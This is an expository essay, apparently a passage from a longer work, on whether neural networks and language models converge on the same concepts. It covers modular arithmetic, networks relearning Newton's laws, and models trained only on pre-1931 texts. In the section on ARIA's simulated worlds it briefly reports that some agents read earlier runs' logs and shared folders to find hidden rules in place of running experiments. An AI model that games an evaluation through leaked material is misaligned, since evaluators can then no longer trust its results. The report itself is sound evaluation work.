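Researchers also disagreed about the other groups. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices accounted for at least 93 percent of the variation in the networks' input and output weights. But the product of the two matrices, which is central to the method, accounted for only 8 to 17 percent of the activity in the middle layer. They argued that the rest was a by-product, and removing it from the network they studied most closely did not harm its performance. The evidence still allowed another interpretation.

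*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found that they relied on *cosets*, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Cosets are the equal-sized classes into which a smaller group inside the main one divides its members. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the first card to third place form a coset. A network can find the right answer by combining several such classes.

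McCracken and colleagues proposed that cosets, the Clock and the Pizza are all versions of one method. They started from the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, one can work separately with remainders after division by 3 and by 4:

1. After division by 3, 8 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0, so the answer must leave 2. This allows 2, 5, 8 and 11.
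2. After division by 4, 8 leaves 0 and 6 leaves 2, so the answer must leave 2. This allows 2, 6 and 10.
3. Only 2 is in both lists.

A circle can also sort numbers by remainder. If each step around it is 120°, then 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land on the same point, because they leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no such exact classes, but some numbers still land close together. McCracken and colleagues called these sets of neighbours *approximate cosets*. Each circle narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the network combines several sets to find it.

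McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use exact remainders whenever the modulus allowed it. Networks instead often learned only one frequency that gave exact remainders and several that didn't, so the researchers broadened their theory. Because they did this after seeing the results, the theory needs other support, and two findings provide some. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted, so each doubling of the modulus added about the same number. They could also replace neurons with simple waves without lowering accuracy, in both transformers and simpler networks and in a wide range of settings, although deeper transformers required more complicated waves after the first layer.

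Some one-layer networks with no adjustable input table learned about *n*/2 frequencies instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they leave open whether these networks are doing something significantly different.

At this point the Clock and the Pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the same plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the two kinds of network are almost the same even in detail. They trained 703 networks (703 of each of four designs, according to the appendix) and examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, more than 99 percent of the variation within a group of first-layer neurons lay in two dimensions, in the arrangement expected of the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock's arrangement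 is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

In a design that received the two numbers separately, the first layer kept both numbers' positions on the circle, which takes four dimensions, instead of merging them into a midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of representation because the midpoint is a simplified version of the two positions.

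Networks with similar first layers can still differ in their output. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used the same measure on networks that learned to add modulo 31 under different learning rules. Every run had a value between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the Clock network's. The paper also found that the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81 percent of the variation in the other's output, so a good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other. Nor does a Clock-like output prove that a network multiplies in the way the Clock requires, because a network that keeps both positions could produce it too.

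### How finely to describe an idea

Whether these networks share an idea depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description of the network's method | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| It gives the right answer | Yes, if training succeeded |
| It combines several rough sets of possible answers | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| It adds angles or uses midpoints | Zhong and colleagues found both, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute the difference |
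| It uses particular frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |

Anyone claiming convergence therefore has to specify the level of description at which the methods match. The description must also exclude some methods that would work, because a match is no evidence of convergence if almost any working method would fit. McCracken and colleagues' description is broad, but it excludes a memorised table and the usual human method of adding and then subtracting the modulus. Agreement at that level is therefore informative, especially as it covers several network designs.

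People get the same answers by subtraction, so the problem alone doesn't lead every learner to the idea of combining waves. That idea must come partly from the kind of learner. All these networks have continuous weights that training adjusts a little at a time, and waves may suit them better than a rule with a sudden jump at 12. This supports Rescher's view that knowledge comes from both the world and the inquirer. It is also hard to say what counts as one idea when networks learn rival formulations of mechanics.

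Something similar may happen in much larger networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The model uses the same compact mechanism for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its training text contained many sums, so its correct answers are not rediscoveries. The text probably contained much less about how a network could calculate them, so the model may have found its method more independently than its answers.

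Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claimed much more broadly that AI networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which things are similar. One test checks whether pictures that are close together in a vision model have captions that are close together in a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the analysis with newer models and found that the trend levelled off. It also noted that the earlier evidence came from small datasets in which each picture matched exactly one caption. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree much less with each other than with models of their own kind. Gideoni,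 Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the gap comes from the data, so larger models won't close it. The level of description matters here too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when researchers compare nearest neighbours, and two models can agree that a cat is closer to a dog than to a car but still arrange everything else differently.

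## Laws of motion learned from data

A learner might predict motion well without arriving at Isaac Newton's ideas, just as a network can add correctly without using the method people use. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit decades before Newton explained the ellipse by a force.

Newton's second law is that the total force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. His third law is that any two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. His law of gravitation gives the gravitational force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ a distance *r* apart as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

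### Gravity from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from the movements of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. NASA's HORIZONS system supplied their positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The researchers trained a network on the first 30 years of data, without giving it any masses, and kept the last three years for testing.

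The network processed each of the 465 pairs of bodies separately. It computed a vector using the distance and direction from one body to the other and an adjustable number for each body. It assigned this vector to one body and the opposite vector to the other. To get a body's acceleration, it added up the body's vectors and divided the sum by the body's number. Training adjusted the network's weights and the bodies' numbers together until the accelerations matched the data.

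This design makes the arrows represent forces and the numbers represent masses. Reversing the arrow applies Newton's third law, and dividing the total by the body's number applies his second. The researchers also assumed that the law is the same everywhere, and they rotated the data at random so that the network would treat all directions alike. The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

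They then used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search tried over 100 million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored each one by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. The network's estimates of the masses had been off by 9.1 percent on average, but refitting them with the formula cut the error to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

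The mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's mass cancels out of its own motion, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but the planet is also harder to accelerate by the same proportion. Its mass can therefore be inferred only from its effect on other bodies.

A learner that already thinks in terms of forces can derive the inverse-square law in a few steps. A planet moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* has an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's third law, *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*². By 1684, Edmond Halley, Christopher Wren and Robert Hooke had all considered an inverse-square force. The inverse-square law is therefore a good candidate for an idea that capable learners are forced to reach, but only if they already have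 Newton's second law. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method needed Newton's second and third laws, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

The data also depended on the law that the network was supposed to find. HORIZONS calculates the positions of the 31 bodies, at half-hour intervals over 33 years, from a model of gravity that NASA has fitted to observations. The positions are very accurate, but they are not direct observations.

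### Good predictions without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network designed without Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *r*² above 0.9999.

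To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data allow several. The probe gives a learner very little information about a new task and examines how it fills in the rest:

1. **Choose the quantities that matter in the theory.** For Newtonian mechanics, these are the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*.
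2. **Make up a small task.** The researchers turned each state into a single number by a weighted sum and gave a copy of the network 100 examples to learn from.
3. **Test the copy on new orbits.** They recorded the numbers it predicted.
4. **Repeat with other tasks.** They made 100 copies, each with its own task, and checked whether orbits in similar states consistently received similar predictions.

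They compared the copies with an *oracle*, a simple program that was given the true state. A network that had inferred the state should have generalised as the oracle did, but the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The researchers also trained it to predict forces. They gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to five samples of its predictions. Each sample yielded a different formula, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When an oracle made the predictions, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

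The five formulas do not show that the network used five laws. Vafa and colleagues describe the samples as different galaxies, but each was 1,000 random points from the same test set, and the same network made all the predictions. If its predictions followed no simple formula, the search could easily find a different poor approximation for each sample.

The test of force strength was also partly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the simulated paths contained no information about that mass, for the same reason that Lemos and colleagues had trouble with Mercury and Venus. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing two forces from each test system. The missing information can't explain the poor predictions for our own solar system, because they scaled those forces so that the planet's mass did not matter. In another experiment they used two bodies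 of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks may instead learn little more than their training task requires. Networks that nearly always predicted legal moves often got the arrangement of pieces wrong when the researchers trained them to reconstruct it. But the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one.

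### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the 7,000 symbols. Neighbouring intervals started out as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the network published by Vafa and colleagues could read a coordinate from its symbols with an *r*² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this badly can hardly calculate an inverse-square force.

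They therefore trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, using simpler simulations with one planet and a fixed sun. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse.

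| Positions available to the network | *r*² for the force | *r*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions the network represented Kepler's ellipse, and with two it represented Newton's force. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δ*t*².

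The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. To predict well, a network given only two positions has to get the third term right, which contains the acceleration and is therefore proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues call the restriction to two positions a minimal assumption, but they chose it with hindsight, because Newton's equations need exactly two.

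The network with 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces sensitivity to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description in this case. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which don't show whether the network would use the force in a new task. They have found a likely cause of the failure that Vafa and colleagues reported, but this doesn't refute the earlier result.

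Both sets of simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws were enough to predict these orbits, so training on them did little to favor Newton's laws. In the real solar system, planets disturb each other's orbits. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, a deviation that Kepler's laws alone could not have explained.

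### Variables that people don't use

All of these networks received positions, so somebody had already decided what to measure. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, instead started from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two variables are enough to describe the state of a swinging pendulum. People normally use its angle and the speed at which the angle changes.

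Chen and colleagues first trained a network to compress two successive frames into a much shorter list of numbers and to predict the next two frames from it. They then estimated how many independent quantities the lists contained by treating each list as a point in space and counting its neighbours within different distances. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance gives about twice as many neighbours. If they lie on a surface, it gives about four times as many, and with *d* independent quantities it gives about 2*ᵈ* times as many. Finally, a second network compressed each list to *d* numbers.

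The method found two variables for the single pendulum, four for a double pendulum with rigid arms and six for one with an elastic arm, the same numbers that physicists use. But Chen and colleagues had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the result relied on some knowledge of mechanics.

The learned variables differed from the ones people use. To recover the familiar quantities, the researchers had to train another network on examples with known angles and speeds. That network's angle error was about 6 degrees for the single pendulum and about 10 degrees for each arm of the rigid double pendulum.

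The task did not favour angle and speed over other pairs of variables. If *a* is the angle and *b* the speed, then *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* contain the same information, because their sum is 2*a* and their difference is 2*b*. Infinitely many other pairs would work too. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network that learned from motion under gravity also found the right number of quantities, but each was a mixture of distance and velocity. The method in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that make the system's behaviour smooth, which rules out some awkward choices but leaves many others possible.

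The system therefore seems to determine how many variables are needed, but not which ones. People prefer angles and speeds partly because they can measure them directly and because the same quantities are useful for wheels, doors and planets. Neither reason applies to a network that only has to predict one video. This fits Rescher's view of scientific concepts.

### Total energy and the Lagrangian

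Two learners can have the same variables and still describe a motion differently. Consider a 1-kilogram weight on a spring that pulls it back with a force equal to its displacement, *x*, and let *y* be its velocity. In Newton's description, the weight's acceleration is −*x*. Physicists also use two other descriptions:

- **Hamiltonian.** This description starts from the total energy, *H* = *y*²/2 + *x*²/2, where *y*²/2 is the energy of motion and *x*²/2 is the energy stored in the spring. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, changes in the direction that lowers the stored energy, at a rate equal to the steepness of that energy. For this spring the rate is −*x*.
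- **Lagrangian.** This description starts from the difference between the two energies, *L* = *y*²/2 − *x*²/2. Imagine every path the weight could take between two points in a fixed time, and add up *L* along each one. On the actual path, a tiny change to the path makes almost no difference to the total. This condition also gives an acceleration of −*x*.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built a network called MASS to see which description of motion it would learn. For each physical system, MASS learns a single function *S* of position and velocity, which can resemble the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms that combine position, velocity and the slopes of *S*. The 172 included the terms needed for both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian descriptions, so the network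 could learn either one without having to form new terms.

Fu and colleagues trained networks from up to 1,000 random seeds. They began with the spring and added a new system every 10,000 steps: a pendulum, a gravity problem, a spring that obeys Einstein's relativity, and two invented variations on that spring. The final layer had to work for all the systems introduced so far.

In one test of agreement, Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of the first four systems separately. For each network, they found the main pattern in how the contributions of the 172 terms varied from example to example, then compared these patterns between networks. The patterns were nearly always strongly correlated, and they concluded that "two AI scientists do agree". But they note in an appendix that on these simple systems the main pattern corresponds mostly to the true acceleration. Any two accurate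 networks must agree on the acceleration, so the test mainly shows that the networks gave the same answer, not that they had the same idea.

Another test looked at the function *S*. The researchers fitted it with *c*₁ × (kinetic energy) + *c*₂ × (potential energy), where kinetic energy is the energy of motion and potential energy is stored energy. They called a network Hamiltonian if *c*₁ and *c*₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. With only the spring or the pendulum to explain, more than 90 percent of the networks were Hamiltonian. From the gravity problem onwards, they shifted towards the Lagrangian description. A closer comparison, which also included a double pendulum, gave the same picture:

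| System | Fit to Lagrangian (*r*²) | Fit to Hamiltonian (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian description is the only available theory that stays accurate on all the systems, but this is largely because of the choice of variables. A Hamiltonian description uses momentum, and MASS received velocity. The two have the same value for the ordinary spring, but under relativity momentum grows faster than velocity, so the network could not fit the relativistic systems well with a Hamiltonian in the variables it had. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the shift toward the Lagrangian description not extremely surprising. Like BACON's result, the shift depended on which variables were in the data. In the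 gravity problem, however, momentum and velocity still had the same value, so the variables do not explain why the shift began there.

Adding systems also simplified what the networks learned. One network trained only on the spring used 42 important terms, although −*x* alone would have been enough. Many of the terms were interchangeable because they behaved alike on a simple system. In another network, the number of important terms used for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as it learned the other systems. Some seeds fitted the spring but failed on the pendulum or on gravity. Others failed on an easy system and recovered when harder ones were added.

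The order of the systems also mattered. When Fu and colleagues put the harder systems first, the networks relied more on other terms. This is a small case of the contingency that Hacking asked about, since what the networks learned still depended on which systems came first.

### Invented worlds with hidden rules

Asking a language model to rediscover Newton's laws proves little, because it has read about them. One solution is to train it only on older texts, as in the proposed test with relativity. Another is to invent laws that are in no textbook. The British research-funding agency ARIA did this in five simulated worlds, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that produce results unlike those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details secret so they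 don't end up in training data.

A program called Albert lets a language model investigate these worlds with three to six simulated instruments. The model explores a world, proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, chooses one, runs the experiment and repeats the process. It stops when it judges that it has the complete theory, or after 24 hours.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
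|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

ARIA also tested earlier models and saw a significant improvement over the previous six months. The rules these models found are fairly good evidence that language models can go beyond what they remember, since the rules were unfamiliar and secret. But the scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, with no penalty for wrong rules. A model equally likely to find one, two or three rules in a run would average 2 per run, but its best of three runs would average about 2.7. ARIA did not report how often separate runs found the same rules, which would be the useful figure for the question of convergence.

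In early runs, some agents could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to learn the rules by reading about previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA did not consider this irrational, since old logs are useful evidence. But the leakage meant that the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA isolated each run and restricted its memory.

ARIA is also concerned that such worlds may suit language models if language models help to write them. Worlds written by people may likewise suit people, because a person who invents a world chooses its rules and the instruments for observing it, and will probably choose rules that can be stated in human concepts. An agent that finds those rules has shown that it can experiment, but not that it would have arrived at the same concepts from studying nature.

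### What further evidence can settle

Philosophers say evidence *underdetermines* a theory when the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. Some rivals make different predictions that nobody has tested yet. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions predict the same motion for a single planet around a fixed sun, but different motion when a second planet disturbs the first. Further observations can eliminate one of them.

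Learners can agree with each other and all be wrong. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that rival models may make the same predictions because they all leave out the same mechanism. They trained a program to propose a missing mechanism together with an experiment that would reveal it. In one example, the true law levelled off at high values but looked like a straight line over the range already tested. The program chose an experiment 2.6 times beyond that range, which exposed the difference.

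The program identified the right mechanism in 89.5 percent of 400 simulated systems, using at most 32 experiments on each. A version that chose mechanisms and experiments separately did so in 79.5 percent. Both versions chose from a list of mechanisms that the researchers supplied. When the true mechanism was missing from the list, the main program detected that the list was inadequate in 88 percent of cases and accepted a false model in 5.5 percent.

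Other rival descriptions make the same predictions in every possible experiment, so they cannot be distinguished by further data. The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions of a spring are equivalent in this way if each has the variables it needs. So are two descriptions of a pendulum, one using its angle and speed and the other using a reversible mixture of the two. Ma and colleagues accept any of a set of equivalent formulas when experiments cannot single one out. Physicists faced the same situation in 1926 with matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two theories of the atom that seemed different until Erwin Schrödinger showed that they were equivalent.

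Learners who settle on different but equivalent descriptions of motion agree about how the world behaves, but they may find different next steps easy. Schrödinger built his wave equation from the Hamiltonian. More than 15 years later, Richard Feynman developed a method that gives the same predictions by adding up contributions from every possible path, which he calculated from the Lagrangian. A choice between equivalent descriptions that could have gone either way can therefore affect which ideas people find next and how soon.

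## Language models trained only on old texts

The networks that learned mechanics worked from coordinates, videos or tables that somebody had prepared. A language model can start from what past physicists had, mostly books and papers. But a present-day model's training data also includes later texts.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a way around this at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* presents this "Einstein test" as his indicator of true artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he predicts a system will pass it within the next decade.

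Einstein developed two theories of relativity. The special theory, from 1905, assumes that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed in a straight line. One consequence is that moving clocks run slow. The general theory extends this to accelerated motion and explains gravity as a curvature of space and time.

Giving a current model the old evidence with the names removed would be cheaper than training a new model on old texts, but it doesn't work for relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a language model with 20 billion weights on five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented. Each dispute had two rival explanations, and the model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time with the names included and 48 percent with them removed,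 about the same as guessing. However, it still picked relativity every time without the names. The theory's formulas contain the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

### A fuller version of the test

In May 2026, five researchers turned the idea into a protocol that could use any great discovery:

1. **Submission.** The developers give the testers the system's design and training procedure.
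2. **Old knowledge.** A panel of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The testers make sure that the system learns from nothing else.
3. **Guidance.** The testers tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time.
4. **Experiments.** The system can request experiments. A team of experts supplies the result if it was available at the time or if scientists could have obtained it then. Otherwise the team replies that the experiment isn't feasible. The system may then design its own approach, and the team has to get it carried out.
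5. **Verdict.** The system runs until it claims success or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

In the fourth step, the learner does part of the discovery itself if it chooses the right experiment to request. BACON had no such choice, because people had already decided which quantities went into its table.

The third step risks framing the problem with hindsight. The researchers warn against highlighting facts that only later turned out to matter, but one of their examples is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein derived this effect from his theory in 1905, and physicists first measured it in 1938. A system given this effect at the start therefore has one of the theory's most surprising results as a clue.

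In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed evaluating the questions a model produces as well as its answers. His test would take a recent discovery that should not be in the model's training data and check whether the model starts producing the right questions about it.

### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla made a small attempt of this kind in Machina Mirabilis (2026). His model, GPT-1900, has about 3.3 billion weights. He trained it on about 22 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) from before 1900 and then gave it problems that physicists solved later.

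Training on old texts was only the first stage. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's page for one version of the model, lists further training on physics texts and example answers. The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. Hla used a modern language model to write questions and judge answers in this later training.

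One of the problems was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. The electrons' energy depends on the light's frequency, and below a certain frequency none come out. This is hard to explain if light is a wave whose energy is spread evenly. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the frequency.

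Hla's prompt lists the observations and the assumptions of classical physics, and asks which assumption is wrong. It therefore does much of the work for the model:

- **It selects the observations.** Philipp Lenard showed only in 1902 that the electrons' energy doesn't depend on brightness, so a model with older texts has to be told. But physicists at the time had to recognise this result as important among a great many others.
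- **It states the assumptions.** A physicist who has always treated light as a continuous wave may not notice that this is an assumption at all.
- **It says that one of them is wrong.** Lenard thought the electrons already had their energy inside the atom and that light only triggered their release. This explanation let him keep the wave theory.

Einstein also reached the idea of light quanta differently, through the thermodynamics of radiation, which takes up most of his 1905 paper. The photoelectric effect comes near the end, as one of several applications. Someone who builds a prompt around the effect already knows that the idea worked best there.

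Providing a list of assumptions to choose from also makes lucky guesses more likely. Suppose a test has four problems, each with five assumptions to choose from. A program that picks at random will get at least one problem right 59 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁴ is about 0.59, but it will get all four right only about once in 600 attempts. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence, though four would be hard to explain by guessing.

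Even a full set could come from the reinforcement learning. Before that training, GPT-1900 preferred classical terms. If each round doubles the odds of an answer that the judge scores highly, an answer that the model first gave once in 200 attempts will appear more than half the time after eight rounds. The judge was trained on modern physics, so its scores could push the model toward modern physics even if the model never trained on a modern sentence.

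Using different questions for training and testing would only partly solve this. The training rewarded the model for explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails, so the model could learn that the old theory is usually at fault. Hla also took version 6 from the training step that scored highest on his physics evaluation, and his page recommends version 11 as the best-performing model. Choosing versions by their scores on such problems adds a little more information about the answer each time.

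A useful check would be to give the model a puzzle in which the old theory was right. In the decades after 1900, physicists found that electrons from one kind of radioactive decay seemed to carry away too little energy. Niels Bohr was willing to abandon the conservation of energy, but Wolfgang Pauli correctly suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was taking the rest. If a model rejects the conservation law here as confidently as it rejects the wave theory of light, it has learned from its training a habit of blaming the old theory.

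### talkie and what it shouldn't know

Talkie was the largest of these projects when it was released in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to then. General relativity was already 15 years old by that date, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, including the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

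They checked the cutoff by measuring how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

−log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter. A value of 1 means that the model gives each letter, on average, a probability of one half. talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

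This shows that most later knowledge is missing, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few leaks. Output from talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. It gave his term as 1933 to 1937, although he stayed in office until 1945, so the information may have come from something written during his first term. Output from the 13-billion-weight model also includes some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

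Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They describe models trained only on old texts as free of contamination "by construction", which is true only if the filtering works. Turning scanned pages into text can also cause leaks, because newer AI-based software sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software is less accurate, and makes so many errors that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from its output as from pages that people have typed out. Simple cleaning raises this to 70 percent.

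Training talkie to be a chatbot also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old works as examples of questions and answers. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies, and used conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6, for a last round of training. After the judging stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

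They also tested whether talkie could learn to program in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. They showed it several short programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt worked. It did far worse than models trained on web pages and solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. Its best-known success was a program to decode a cipher. The prompt contained the encoding program, which moved each letter five places forward, and talkie changed a plus sign in it to a minus.

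The model can hardly have remembered this answer, and Levine and colleagues suggest that it understood the idea of an inverse operation. But the prompt supplied everything except one character. As with the photoelectric problem, people had set up the task so that the model had only a short step left.

### Checking a cutoff of 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and concentrated on keeping later knowledge out of it. The model has 7.24 billion weights, and its training texts contain 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the texts, and made a new list of tokens so that the vocabulary didn't come from modern text either.

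They also restricted the examples they used to train the model to answer questions. Every word in an answer had to come from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still helped write questions and rank answers, but it couldn't introduce a word like "spacetime" into an answer unless the passage contained it.

To look for leaks, the researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The generous scoring rule counted an answer if it added something correct to the description in the question, and the strict rule also required the right year.

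| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, generous | Events after the cutoff, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (larger set of example answers) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie (chat version) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The small numbers in the last column probably understate how many later events leaked into the training texts, because these models forget or never learn most of what they read. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events that its texts might have covered. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its 0.6 percent would mean that about 3 percent of later events had leaked into its texts. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to learn. A stronger model trained on the same texts would therefore recall more leaked events, and the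 Einstein test needs a stronger model.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM's training data to their source, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date a journal or other series by its first year, so a volume from 1964 can be listed as older than 1913 if the series began before then. This is especially worrying for a test of relativity, since physicists published and discussed the theory in such journals. Luo and colleagues also point out that their questions can't detect every kind of leak, such as later social values.

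### Models too weak for failure to count

A learner's failure to reach an idea means little if the learner is weak, and Luo and colleagues' results on school science questions show how weak the historical models are. The questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
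|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions, so we would learn almost nothing about relativity from its failure to find it. Its successes are also harder to attribute to reasoning, so hints in the prompt and the scoring are a more likely explanation.

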